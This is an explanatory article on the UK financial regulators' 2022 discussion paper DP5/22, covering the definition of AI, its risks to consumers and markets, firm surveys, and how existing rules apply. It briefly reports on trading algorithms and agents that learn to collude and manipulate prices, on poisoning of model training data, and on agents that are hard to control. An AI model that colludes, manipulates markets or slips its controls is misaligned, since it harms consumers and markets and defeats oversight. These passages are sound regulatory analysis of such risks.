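# Discussion Paper DP5/22: UK financial regulators on artificial intelligence and machine learning

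## What the paper was, and whether regulators should define AI

*DP5/22* is a discussion paper on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in UK financial services, including machine learning, the branch of AI in which software works out its own rules from data. Three financial regulators published it jointly on 11 October 2022: the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They made no rules in the paper but put 19 questions to financial firms, technology companies, academics and anyone else with a view. They mainly wanted to find out whether the existing rules for financial firms are adequate for AI or whether AI needs rules of its own. They first asked whether to define AI in their rulebooks, since a rule about AI needs a way to identify what counts as AI.

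### Three regulators with different jobs

Each regulator's interest in AI follows from the objectives Parliament has given it. The Bank looks after monetary and financial stability and supervises market infrastructure, such as payment systems and the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers. The PRA, which is part of the Bank, supervises banks, insurers and large investment firms. Its general objective is to promote their safety and soundness, and with insurers it must also help to protect policyholders. Competition is a secondary objective for the PRA but a main one for the FCA, alongside protecting consumers and the integrity of the financial system. In 2023, after the paper came out, Parliament gave the PRA and the FCA a further secondary objective, to support the growth and international competitiveness of the economy.

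So the same flaw can be the responsibility of different regulators. The regulators gave the example of poor data. In a system that deals with customers, it is mainly a consumer protection problem. In a trading system, it may threaten the soundness of the firm and, in a bad enough case, the stability of the financial system. Some of the problem falls to other bodies, because the Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act.

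### A paper that binds nobody

The regulators use a discussion paper to collect views before they have settled on a proposal. If they then want a new rule, they normally publish a draft in a consultation paper and take comments again before making it. A discussion paper imposes no enforceable requirements on firms, but it can explain how the regulators interpret existing rules, and a long chapter of DP5/22 does that.

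One of the paper's two sources was the AI Public-Private Forum, which the Bank had announced in June 2019 and ran with the FCA for a year from October 2020. Experts from finance, technology firms and universities met four times, with workshops in between, and published a final report in February 2022. They spoke for themselves, not their employers. The regulators concluded from the forum that the private sector wanted them to have a role in the safe adoption of AI. The later responses to DP5/22 make this less surprising, because firms mostly wanted help with the rules they already had.

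The discussion paper also grew out of the UK government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*, a policy paper published in July 2022. Ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, who would apply a common set of principles in their own sectors. The principles would not be statutory at first. Ministers also declined to set a single definition of AI and left regulators to work out detailed definitions for their own sectors. The financial regulators took up that task three months later, when they asked about a definition in DP5/22.

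Questions 1 and 2 cover the regulators' remits and the definition of AI, and questions 3 to 7 cover its benefits and risks. The remaining twelve are about which rules apply to AI, where those rules are unclear, and who inside a firm should be accountable for it. The deadline for responses was 10 February 2023.

On 30 November 2022, seven weeks into that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The discussion paper predated it, and its example of a technique complex enough to be opaque was the convolutional neural network, a design used mainly on images. Some respondents did consider generative AI, and warned that it might spread quickly through finance and that customers might trust financial advice it had made up. The IRSG's *International Regulatory Strategy Group response to BoE / FCA DP5/22* (2023) told the regulators to expect around 100 trillion trained parameters in GPT-4, which was then unreleased.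 That figure was a popular rumour that OpenAI never confirmed.

The regulators received 54 responses, which they summarised in a feedback statement on 26 October, the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), numbered FS23/6 by the FCA. Industry bodies sent almost a quarter of the responses and banks another fifth. The regulators saw no significant difference of opinion between sectors.

These numbers need careful reading because the regulators anonymised the responses, sorted them into themes by their own judgement, and usually reported "most" or "some" without a count. Not everyone answered every question. One response may also be on behalf of hundreds of firms, since UK Finance (2023), the banking trade body, represents more than 300. "Most respondents" therefore means most of the responses received, which came largely from organisations that any new rules would bind or from their representatives.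 The feedback statement contains no policy proposals, and the regulators said nobody should read it as a signal of their plans.

### Where AI starts

In earlier, expressly non-legal publications, the Bank and the FCA had already given a working definition of AI as the study and building of "computer systems able to perform tasks which previously required human intelligence". This is adequate for a survey but far too broad for a legal test. The IRSG, a joint venture of the City of London Corporation and the industry group TheCityUK, showed the problem using a near-identical definition from the Financial Stability Board. Read literally, the definition would cover a cash machine, because it does work that bank tellers used to do.

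Defining AI in finance is also difficult because the field already uses related terms. An algorithm is a procedure that a computer follows, and the regulators define "algorithmic trading" but not "algorithm". A model is, roughly, a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, and the PRA had defined the word in its proposals on model risk management (how a bank tests and monitors the models it relies on). Neither an algorithm nor a model has to be AI. The regulators used "AI system" to mean all the parts that take in, process, store and output data, so one system may contain several algorithms, models and datasets. A mortgage lender's system, for instance, might use one model to estimate income, another to estimate the risk of default, and other software to apply the cut-off. A rule that applied to single models could miss problems caused by how these parts interact.

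Authorities elsewhere had tried two ways of deciding what counts as AI. One is a legal definition, and the feedback statement cites the EU's AI Act as an example. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal, as the Council of Europe quotes it, covered software built with any of a list of techniques, if the software could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals that humans had set. The list ranged from machine learning to ordinary statistics. Legislators later dropped the list, and the Act as adopted in 2024 defines an AI system largely by whether it has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. The EU could hardly do without some definition, because the Act's duties apply to AI systems and it has to be clear which systems those are.

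The other way is to describe AI by its characteristics. The UK government did this in its white paper of March 2023, which kept the two characteristics from the July 2022 policy paper:

- Adaptivity: developers train the system on data, and it then works from patterns that people often cannot see, which makes its results hard to explain.
- Autonomy: some systems make decisions without a human's continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for them.

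Ministers chose adaptivity and autonomy as the defining characteristics of AI because both cause a regulatory problem, and a cash machine has neither. They thought they could manage without a rigid legal definition because they were not planning blanket rules for particular technologies. In 2022 they had also rejected setting no boundary on what counts as AI, because businesses would not know whether the rules applied to them and the courts might end up defining AI case by case.

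The regulators saw three arguments for a more precise definition of AI in their own rulebooks. It would give firms and regulators a common language, help different regulators respond to AI in the same way, and give everyone a basis for deciding whether a rule covered a particular use.

DP5/22 lists four difficulties with defining AI. The field moves so fast that a definition may soon be out of date. A definition that is too broad makes regulation imprecise and disproportionate. A definition may also leave out products that it should cover. Finally, if classing a system as AI brings obligations, firms have a reason to argue that their systems are not AI.

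Lawyers disagreed about which approach the regulators preferred. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian firm, thought the Bank leaned towards a legal definition, while Brandon Wong, a solicitor at Burges Salmon, thought the regulators favoured the alternative. The text weakly supports Wong's reading, as the regulators wrote only that other approaches "could potentially be more suitable".

### Two models to try the arguments on

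Insurers have long priced motor policies with generalised linear models, or GLMs. In a typical one, the insurer estimates the expected cost of claims, μ, from facts about the driver and the car:

log μ = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact, such as whether the driver is under 25, and each b is a weight estimated from past claims. Because the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, each fact multiplies the expected cost. Suppose the base cost is £300, being under 25 multiplies it by 1.8, and a city postcode multiplies it by 1.2. The expected cost is then £648, and anyone in the call centre could explain why. They could not if the model used several hundred facts, with extra terms for how they interact. The regulators made the same point when they named GLMs among the traditional models that do not use AI but may be just as hard to understand or explain.

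Whether a GLM counts as AI depends on the definition. Under the regulators' old working definition it probably does, since setting premiums used to take an actuary's judgement. Under the EU's 2021 proposal it did, because the list of techniques included statistical approaches. Under the Act as adopted, people disagree. The European Commission issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025, and the Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) pointed to an exclusion for methods common in underwriting and credit scoring that could take many systems out of the Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* reached the opposite conclusion about logistic regression, a kind of GLM, where it helps to make decisions about people. The law firm Linklaters' *EU* briefing on the guidelines found no clear line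 between complicated ordinary software and AI.

The regulators wrote that traditional models usually have explicit, fixed parameters, while AI models can learn the rules and adjust their parameters step by step. That contrast doesn't settle the question either, because a computer also estimates the weights in a generalised linear model (GLM) from data, usually by repeated approximation. The differences are that a person chose the form of the GLM's equation, and that its weights stay fixed until somebody refits the model.

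I don't think careful drafting can solve the problem of whether to count generalised linear models (GLMs) as AI. If a definition includes them, requirements written with neural networks in mind will also apply to models that actuaries have used for decades, which is the regulators' worry about breadth. If it excludes them, an insurer that overcharges a group of customers through an opaque GLM could face less scrutiny than a rival that does the same with a neural network, even though the customers lose the same amount.

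The second case is a lender whose credit model updates itself every night on the latest repayments. Any of the definitions above would cover it, so the firm and its regulators would use the same word and agree on scope, as supporters of a definition hope. The difficulty is that the model the lender tested and approved in January is no longer the model that turns down an applicant in June. Even with a definition of AI, somebody still has to decide how often to retest it.

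The lender might also switch off the nightly updates, retrain the model by hand every quarter, and argue that it no longer learns. The regulators feared this kind of relabelling. Careful wording can block some of it. Freshfields, another law firm, reads the EU guidelines to mean that a capacity to adapt counts towards AI status even if nobody has activated it. But quarterly retraining with a human check may well be the safer design, so a rule that nudges lenders towards it would not be a serious problem.

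### The answers to Questions 1 and 2

Most respondents told the regulators that a definition of AI for the financial sector would not help. According to the Bank of England's feedback statement, they said a definition would soon be out of date, could be too broad or too narrow, and would encourage firms to arrange their activities to fall outside it. The discussion paper had already raised these concerns. The respondents' one new reason was that a definition might conflict with the regulators' practice of writing rules that apply regardless of the technology used.

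The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries said in *Bank of England Discussion Paper DP5/22 Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) that a definition built on a list of current algorithms could be obsolete within a couple of years. UK Finance stressed the problem of having one definition for finance, another for the UK and several more abroad. If the regulators insisted on a definition, it suggested starting from the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to limit conflicts.

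A minority of respondents wanted a definition, to stop firms from misreading requirements or applying them inconsistently. A few liked the idea of a broad definition not specific to finance. Some said that whether a definition is needed depends on what the regulators plan to do next. If they write rules that apply only to AI, firms will need to know what counts as AI. UK Finance, which opposed an "AI rulebook", agreed that such a rulebook would probably require a definition.

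The majority's answer is therefore less independent than it looks, because firms that do not want AI rules have a reason to oppose the definition those rules would need. Their arguments are still good, as the GLM example shows, but they apply to a certain kind of rule as much as to a definition.

The opponents of a single strict definition of AI still needed either several small definitions or a loose one. UK Finance wanted guidance on particular risks, and accepted that the guidance would probably have to define words like "autonomous", "adaptable" and "opaque". The IRSG preferred to look at how autonomous and adaptable a system is, but asked for guidance precise enough for firms to tell which of their activities it covered. The actuaries wanted a simple, broad description of AI, because a regulator clearly has to say what is in scope.

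On Question 2, about alternatives, most respondents favoured a technology-neutral approach based on principles and outcomes. In a principles-based approach, regulators state a general duty and each firm works out what it means for a given use. Focusing on outcomes means looking at what happens to customers and markets, whether or not a computer made the decision. Respondents also wanted the effort to be in proportion to the risk of each application. Some thought the existing framework was adequate but recognised that particular risks might need targeted guidance or intervention.

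### Technology neutrality and its exception

Technology-neutral rules neither require nor forbid a particular technology. The regulators described this as their general approach, but qualified it with "usually" and "generally". They kept the right to issue technology-specific rules and guidance where a technology changes the risks of a firm's activities, or where firms struggle to see how existing rules apply to it.

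Their example was cloud computing, where a firm rents computing power and storage from an outside provider. The FCA has guidance for firms that outsource to the cloud (FG16/5), and the PRA covers the subject in its supervisory statement on outsourcing (SS2/21). The underlying duties apply to outsourcing and risk in general, and the guidance explains how to meet them when the supplier is a cloud company.

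The cloud example suggests that regulators could avoid much of the argument over definitions by using guidance, because a vague definition of AI does much less harm there than in a rule. A firm that wrongly decides that guidance on AI does not cover its pricing model misses useful advice, but the general duty to treat customers properly still applies to the model. If the firm makes the same mistake about an AI-only rule, there may be no other duty that applies. Where the regulators want a hard rule, they can define a narrow activity, as they already do with algorithmic trading.

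The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2022) sorts other countries' responses to AI into general AI laws, principles for the financial sector, and reviews of existing financial rules. It notes that authorities can review existing rules in a technology-neutral way, which is an advantage because it is hard to define AI or to say where the risks of advanced analytics begin.

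As of December 2026, none of the three regulators appears to have added a general definition of AI to its rulebook. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review of AI's future in retail financial services, led by Sheldon Mills, who had co-signed the foreword to DP5/22. The International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* lists the review's seven recommendations, none of which is to define AI. One is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks, so autonomy remains an important characteristic. Ashley Alder, the FCA's chair, defended the approach based on principles and outcomes when the review came out.

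In October 2026 the FCA followed with *AI in financial services* (2026), a page with examples of good and poor practice, which it updated on 1 December. Respondents to DP5/22 had asked for similar "live" guidance, with examples, that the regulators could revise as the technology changed.

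## The benefits and risks the paper described

Questions 3 to 7 of DP5/22 are about how AI could benefit or harm the people and markets that the regulators protect. The regulators accepted that many of the harms they listed were neither new nor unique to AI, but thought AI could make existing risks worse. They explained how in three stages (data, models and governance), which they took from the AI Public-Private Forum.

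### How a fault spreads

An AI model learns from data, so flaws in the data tend to end up in the model. The Bank of England and the other regulators listed errors, gaps, outliers, historical biases and too little data as problems. AI can also learn from text and images, and the regulators thought firms might need new measures of data quality, such as how well a dataset represents the people it is meant to cover.

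The model itself can also be faulty. Its developers may choose the wrong type of model or build it incorrectly, and a model that works well at first can get worse. AI models can be harder to manage than older models because they can be opaque, can keep changing, and often use far more data and input variables. The harm also depends on how autonomous the model is. A loan officer who reads a model's score may notice that it makes no sense, but if the system rejects applicants by itself, nobody checks the score before the decision.

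A bad model then becomes a governance problem, perhaps because nobody is clearly responsible for the system or because those responsible lack the skills to question it. Poor governance can also cause data problems, as when managers rush a launch and the data is prepared carelessly. The regulators partly allowed for this by counting poor data management among the causes of data risk.

Who gets hurt depends on what the firm uses the system for, so the regulators arranged the benefits and risks by their own objectives.

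### Consumers

The regulators counted wider access to credit as a benefit of AI, along with better matching of customers to products and earlier recognition of people in vulnerable circumstances. For example, someone who has just moved to the UK may have no borrowing record, and a lender may refuse them for that reason alone. AI could let the lender use other evidence that they pay their bills.

Firms can also use what they know about customers to exploit them. A bank that can predict which savers will never move their money could remind them about a better account or leave them on a poor rate. The regulators worried about firms exploiting this sort of inertia, and about harmful price discrimination.

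A lender can also discriminate without meaning to. Even if it deletes race from its data, postcode and spending habits can correlate with race, so the model's decisions may still differ by race. This is called proxy discrimination. Old lending records can make it worse if lenders used to turn a group away, because the model is then trained on few examples of people in that group repaying. The result could breach the Equality Act.

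The three-stage account does not explain exclusion, which can happen without any fault passing from data to model. Suppose an insurer has 90 customers who each cost it £200 a year on average and 10 who each cost £2,000. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone £380 to break even. If AI lets it separate them perfectly, 90 people save £180 each and the other 10 face a price of £2,000, which some of them can't pay. Better data would not fix this harm, because it gets worse as the model gets more accurate.

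### Competition

Financial products are often complicated, which gives the seller an advantage over the buyer. AI could reduce that advantage. Under Open Banking, customers can let other firms see their bank transactions, and an app could use these to work out which account or loan would be cheapest for each customer. If enough customers used such apps, firms would have to compete harder.

The regulators also cited academic research on how AI could help sellers to collude. For example, two lenders might use algorithms that track each other's rates. If one cuts its rate and the other matches it within minutes, the first lender gains hardly any customers and earns less on each loan. Both may therefore keep rates high without anyone at either firm agreeing to it.

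The regulators also worried that fewer new firms might enter the market if competing required scarce staff, large datasets and expensive technology.

### Soundness of firms, and the problem of drift

Banks can use AI to predict more accurately which borrowers will default, partly because it can capture nonlinear relationships. This could help them better estimate how much capital they need. However, a model could lose accuracy as the world changes, a problem known as drift.

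Data drift is a change in the inputs, for example because a lender starts to attract younger applicants. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, for example when borrowers with the same incomes as before default more often because interest rates have gone up. The regulators thought that systems which learn continuously could be more susceptible to both. This is debatable, because a model that learns from recent data should adapt to changes better than one that stopped learning years ago. But it can also learn misleading patterns from a few unusual months, and the bank may not notice if the model is opaque.

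The cost of drift is easiest to see in the standard formula for the loss a bank expects on its loans:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

For example, a bank might have £100m of loans on which it loses 45% of the amount owed when a borrower defaults. Its model correctly estimated the probability of default at 1%, but the true figure has since risen to 2%. The bank therefore reports an expected loss of £0.45m instead of £0.9m.

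A bank with permission to use its own models also feeds the same estimates into a formula for the capital it must hold against losses worse than expected. If these were home loans, the international Basel formula would require about £4.5m of capital at a 1% probability of default and about £7.0m at 2%, before any floors or add-ons. A bank that estimated 1% when the true figure was 2% would therefore hold about £2.5m too little capital, a much bigger gap than the one in expected losses.

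### Insurance policyholders

The benefits for policyholders are faster claims and more tailored cover, for instance based on data from wearable devices or from telematics, which records how someone drives. Life insurers could also use AI to support customers' investment choices.

The regulators illustrated one risk with a medical breakthrough. A model trained only on past patients will misprice policies once a new treatment changes how long people live or how much their care costs. Drift in a claims system could lead an insurer to refuse claims it ought to pay. A model that sets reserves too low is even more serious, because the insurer might be unable to pay undisputed claims.

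### Financial stability

AI could make the whole financial system more efficient and help central banks find patterns in economic data. The regulators' discussion of markets was mostly about what happens when many firms use AI at once.

If firms train similar models on similar data, they may all try to sell at the same moment. This herding makes a fall in prices steeper. The fall can also start a feedback loop, because the lower price is new data for the models, which may then recommend selling more. The regulators thought that trading on signals from social media could leave markets open to manipulation and sudden crashes.

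If many firms rent AI or computing power from the same company, a failure or cyberattack there could also disrupt them all at once. The regulators said little about AI in market infrastructure, such as clearing houses, and asked respondents to tell them more.

### What respondents put first

A majority of respondents wanted the regulators to prioritise consumer protection, according to the Bank of England's feedback statement. Most of them thought data was the main source of harm to consumers and that firms should focus on reducing bias in it. Some added that AI could help firms find unfair treatment they would otherwise miss.

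Views on competition differed. Some thought the cost of data, technology and expertise would favour large established firms, while others saw no major barrier because anyone can use open-source models. The main governance risk was thought to be too little oversight, and some doubted that firms had enough skilled people, especially to check products bought from outside suppliers.

When asked in Question 5 what challenges the paper had missed, some respondents said there were none, while others raised cyberattacks. Attackers might poison the data a model learns from, and if the model is opaque, a firm may struggle to tell tampering from poor performance. Respondents also worried about deepfakes and made-up financial advice from generative AI, which the paper's main text does not discuss. Criminals could use deepfakes for fraud or to spread false news that moves markets.

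Almost half of respondents expected models to become more capable and complex. Some expected firms to buy more of their AI from suppliers and to understand it less well as a result.

### Why there is no single measure of fairness

In Question 7, the regulators asked how to measure AI's benefits and risks, and a number of respondents said the answer depends on the use. For a system that looks for money laundering, they suggested precision (the share of flagged records that turn out to be suspicious) and recall (the share of suspicious records that the system flags). A bank needs both measures, because a system that flagged every record would have perfect recall.

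Around half of those who answered the question thought measures of consumer outcomes mattered most. Around half also stressed the performance of data and models, including drift. One respondent wanted to measure how easily a firm could turn a system off without disrupting its services.

Respondents named half a dozen statistical measures of fairness, and some pointed out that these rest on different ideas of what fairness is. Suppose, for example, that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 80 in group A and 60 in group B would repay it. A lender with a perfect model would approve exactly those 140 people.

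The lender fully satisfies one measure of fairness, equalised odds, which requires the model to approve people who would repay at the same rate in each group, and likewise people who would default. The model does this by approving everyone who would repay and nobody who wouldn't. The lender fails another measure, demographic parity, which requires equal overall approval rates, because the groups' rates are 80% and 60%.

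The lender could instead approve 70 people in each group. It would then refuse 10 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 10 in group B who will default. This would satisfy demographic parity but violate equalised odds. More accurate predictions can't remove this conflict, because the model's predictions were already perfect.

The better measure depends partly on why the repayment rates differ. If group B repays less often because its members have had worse access to jobs, someone may reasonably object to a measure that takes the gap as given. A lender can also count approvals directly, but it can only estimate equalised odds because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. One respondent concluded that regulators and industry needed to work out together which measures suit which uses.

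### What the surveys of firms found

The Bank and the FCA have surveyed firms' use of AI four times, in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026. They published the 2022 survey, the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services*, on the same day as DP5/22. In that survey, 72% of responding firms said they were using or developing machine learning, and firms expected the median number of applications to grow 3.5 times in three years. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* splits the 72% into 58% that used the technology and 14% that planned to.

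The regulators added questions about generative AI in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The latest survey was open to firms until 31 July 2026, and all were encouraged to take part (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions on AI agents. An agent is a system that can take actions towards a goal, for example by using other software.

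The table combines DIGIT's adoption figures with the supplier figures from Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. "High materiality" is the firms' own rating of a system's importance.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Share of high-materiality systems from third parties | – | 35% | 53% |

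The trend is probably real, but the exact growth is doubtful. The regulators cautioned that the respondents and the scope changed between surveys. Firms keen on AI may also be more likely to respond.

Dependence on suppliers is the risk in DP5/22 with the clearest evidence. In 2026 the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. These figures show that firms depend on suppliers, but they do not measure how likely a serious failure is. The critical third parties regime now partly addresses this dependence.

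Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Agents could act within set rules at 46% of these firms, needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting their plans for the coming year.

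The surveys are much weaker evidence on harm to consumers, which respondents to DP5/22 had ranked first. A firm can report how many systems it has without knowing whether one of them discriminates by proxy. Evidence of harm from drift is similarly limited. Loss of accuracy is a familiar problem, but a UK bank holding too little capital because its AI drifted still appears to be hypothetical. Firms would detect drift through ongoing monitoring, so it is not reassuring that only around half of those in the full survey reported doing it.

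### Herding, so far mostly in simulation

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, it chose four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, reliance on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks.

The committee's main argument was that the financial system can become unstable even if each firm manages its own risks well. A fund that sells when prices fall may be acting sensibly, but if all funds do so, they can turn a fall into a crash. The committee also argued that if many banks use models with the same weakness, they will all underestimate the same risk and lend too cheaply against it.

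At the time, insurers already used AI widely for pricing, but its use in managing credit risk was at an early stage. Some trading firms used established techniques to improve their predictions. Autonomous trading models did not seem to be widely used.

A year later the committee still thought that firms were not using generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the financial system, but it had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, reported this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had called for AI stress tests. She added that the risks were likely to increase, perhaps rapidly.

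Breeden was blunter in June, warning that agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded alike to similar prompts, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes Breeden as saying that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that trading agents might also collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026).

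The events these warnings describe have hardly had a chance to happen. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, found that traders think agents that trade are a long way off. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. So the absence of an AI stampede so far is weak evidence about whether one would follow wider use.

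The same Chinese summary describes a Wharton business school simulation in which trading programs that never communicated could still end up manipulating prices just by reacting to each other. The result supports DP5/22's concern about collusion, though the market was artificial.

The Bank is working with other central banks to study herding. In June, the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026). The project, which is still under way, puts AI agents based on large language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers will compare them with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the agents' decisions more or less alike. The comparison matters because simple rules can also cause herding. Breeden's letter also raised the possibility of designing agents' goals to take account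 of public policy, which might reduce herding.

In its latest assessment, in November 2026, the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It had also begun to consider agents that move customers' savings to the best rate. These would benefit the customers, but they could withdraw deposits from a weak bank faster than people would, leaving the bank and the regulators less time to react.

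The committee was more worried about cyber and operational risks. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes these as an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability, and cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control AI agents. In the 2026 survey, 57% of firms rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating to the risk over the next one to three years.

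The committee is also watching a risk that the regulators left out of their 2022 list, which dealt with financial firms' use of AI. Financial firms now also help pay to build it, increasingly through debt, so a sharp fall in the value of AI companies could hurt a lender that runs no AI models. In November the committee described this financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and said it was making stress more likely to spread from one part of the financial system to another.

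## How existing rules apply to AI

In DP5/22 the regulators argued that existing rules cover most of the risks of AI. They therefore mainly explained how those rules apply and asked where the gaps were. Their earlier work with firms had suggested that uncertainty about the rules was slowing the adoption of AI.

For example, a bank might buy a model from an outside supplier and use it to set the interest rate on each personal loan. The bank can see the model's inputs and outputs, but the supplier built it and chose the training data.

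### Fair prices

The most important consumer rules for this bank are in the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Duty was the regulators' main answer to the risk of consumer harm in DP5/22, but firms did not yet have to follow it when the paper came out. It came into force on 31 July 2023 for products still on sale, and a year later for closed ones.

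Under the Consumer Duty, the price of a loan must be reasonable relative to the benefits the customer can expect, which the FCA calls fair value. Lenders may still charge riskier borrowers more, but DP5/22 says firms should be able to monitor, explain and justify differences in price and value that their AI models produce between groups of customers.

For example, the model might charge one group 9% and another 13%. If defaults in the second group cost the bank 2 percentage points more, half of the gap is easy to justify. The other half, about £200 a year on a £10,000 balance, needs another explanation. These customers may take smaller loans, which cost more to run per pound lent. Or the model may be charging them more because they rarely shop around, in which case the bank may be breaching the Duty. The bank has to find out which, even though somebody else built the model. If the loans are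 not fair value, it must put right or limit the harm to existing customers and prevent it for new ones.

The regulators identified no gap in the Consumer Duty, but it protects only retail customers. Where it doesn't apply, the FCA relies on older, less demanding principles about treating customers fairly and communicating clearly.

### Discrimination

The Equality Act 2010 forbids discrimination based on nine protected characteristics, including age, race and sex. The bank's model may still discriminate by proxy, for example by charging renters more when one ethnic group rents more often than others. Under the Act's test for indirect discrimination, the bank would have to show that this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as covering the cost of defaults. The bank could not justify the higher charge just by saying that the supplier designed the model.

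The FCA does not enforce the Act, but it can take action if a discriminatory decision also breaches its own rules. Those rules also cover vulnerable customers who have no relevant protected characteristic. For example, the Consumer Duty requires the bank to consider someone who may be vulnerable because they have just been bereaved.

It is hard for the bank to check whether its prices differ by race, because it needs some information about its customers' race, which lenders often do not hold and which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The regulators noted that a government bill contained a provision on using such data to monitor AI for bias. The government withdrew that bill in March 2023, and its replacement lapsed when Parliament closed for the 2024 election.

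### Competition

The FCA can enforce the Competition Act 1998 in financial services. The Act prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, as well as the abuse of a dominant position. A bank could breach the Act if its supplier sells the same model to rival lenders and the banks knowingly share their pricing plans through it. If the lenders' models learn to match each other's rates on their own, there may be no agreement for the Act to prohibit. DP5/22 lists the FCA's powers but does not discuss this difficulty.

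The FCA can also carry out a market study, even if no one has broken the law, to examine whether some feature of a market, including the use of AI, harms consumers. It can then make rules for the whole market, impose requirements on particular firms, or refer the matter to the Competition and Markets Authority for a deeper investigation. A market study takes longer than stopping an illegal agreement but covers more kinds of behaviour.

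### Data rules

The regulators were more openly doubtful about the data rules. These rules overlap, with several covering data quality, but each applies only to certain firms or data.

| Rules or standards | What they cover | Do they apply to the loan model's data? |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Personal data | Yes, if people can be identified |
| Basel Committee principles on risk data (BCBS 239) | Risk data that systemically important banks combine and report | Only at the largest banks, and only for that purpose |
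| Payment Services Regulations 2017 | Security and quality of data passed to third parties | Only where payment data is involved |
| Basel market risk standard | Market risk data | No |
| Solvency II rules | Insurers' data for reserves and internal models | No |
| MiFIR, on financial markets | Trade data | No |

If the supplier trained the model on anonymous repayment records from another country, data protection law may not apply, because nobody can be identified. None of the rules in the other rows requires the records to resemble the bank's UK customers. The bank would be left with its general duties to have sound governance and risk controls, which don't specify how to judge a training set.

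### Model risk in 2022

In 2022 the UK's rules and principles on model risk management covered only specific uses, such as the models banks use to calculate capital or run stress tests. They did not mention AI, and there was no explicit guidance on how explainable an AI model had to be.

Our bank might therefore have had to test its capital model strictly while no model risk rule covered the model that set its customers' interest rates, even if both models estimated the same borrowers' chances of default. IOSCO, an international body of securities regulators, had recommended continuous testing of AI and a "kill switch" to turn it off. UK rules already set similar requirements for algorithmic trading, but not for loan models.

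In June 2022 the PRA had proposed a remedy, a set of general model risk principles for all UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. The consultation was still open when DP5/22 came out.

### If the supplier fails

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, cope with and recover from disruption. A bank must identify its important business services and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption it can accept. It must be able to stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. For example, if lending has a tolerance of two days and the supplier of the bank's loan-pricing model goes offline, the bank needs another way to price loans within two days, perhaps with an old scorecard.

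These rules and the rules on outsourcing apply whether the bank built the model or bought it. A bank that buys a model remains responsible for managing the risk.

A single bank can do little about the risk from a supplier that hundreds of firms depend on. The regulators raised this problem in an earlier discussion paper, DP3/22. In DP5/22, they noted that companies providing data and AI models might one day become "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system.

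### Proportionality

The gaps above may not all justify new rules, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires the PRA and the FCA to have regard to the principle that a burden should be proportionate to the benefits they expect from it.

If a new rule made every lender pay £200,000 a year to have its pricing model independently tested, a bank with a million loans would spend 20p per loan, and a small lender with 2,000 loans would spend £100. The small lender might stop using AI or stop lending. The benefit of a new rule also depends on what existing rules achieve. If the Consumer Duty already prohibits an unfair price, a second prohibition that applies only to AI adds cost but little protection.

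Proportionality does not always favour small firms, because a small lender can overcharge a customer as badly as a big bank can. IOSCO's guidance suggests considering the system's complexity, autonomy and effect on clients, as well as the activity itself.

### Few barriers, but weak data rules

Many respondents said there were no regulatory barriers to the safe use of AI in UK finance, according to the Bank of England's feedback statement. Others named data protection and privacy as barriers. One thought the UK GDPR amounted to a ban on automated decisions, and a few objected to rules that make firms keep data in a particular country.

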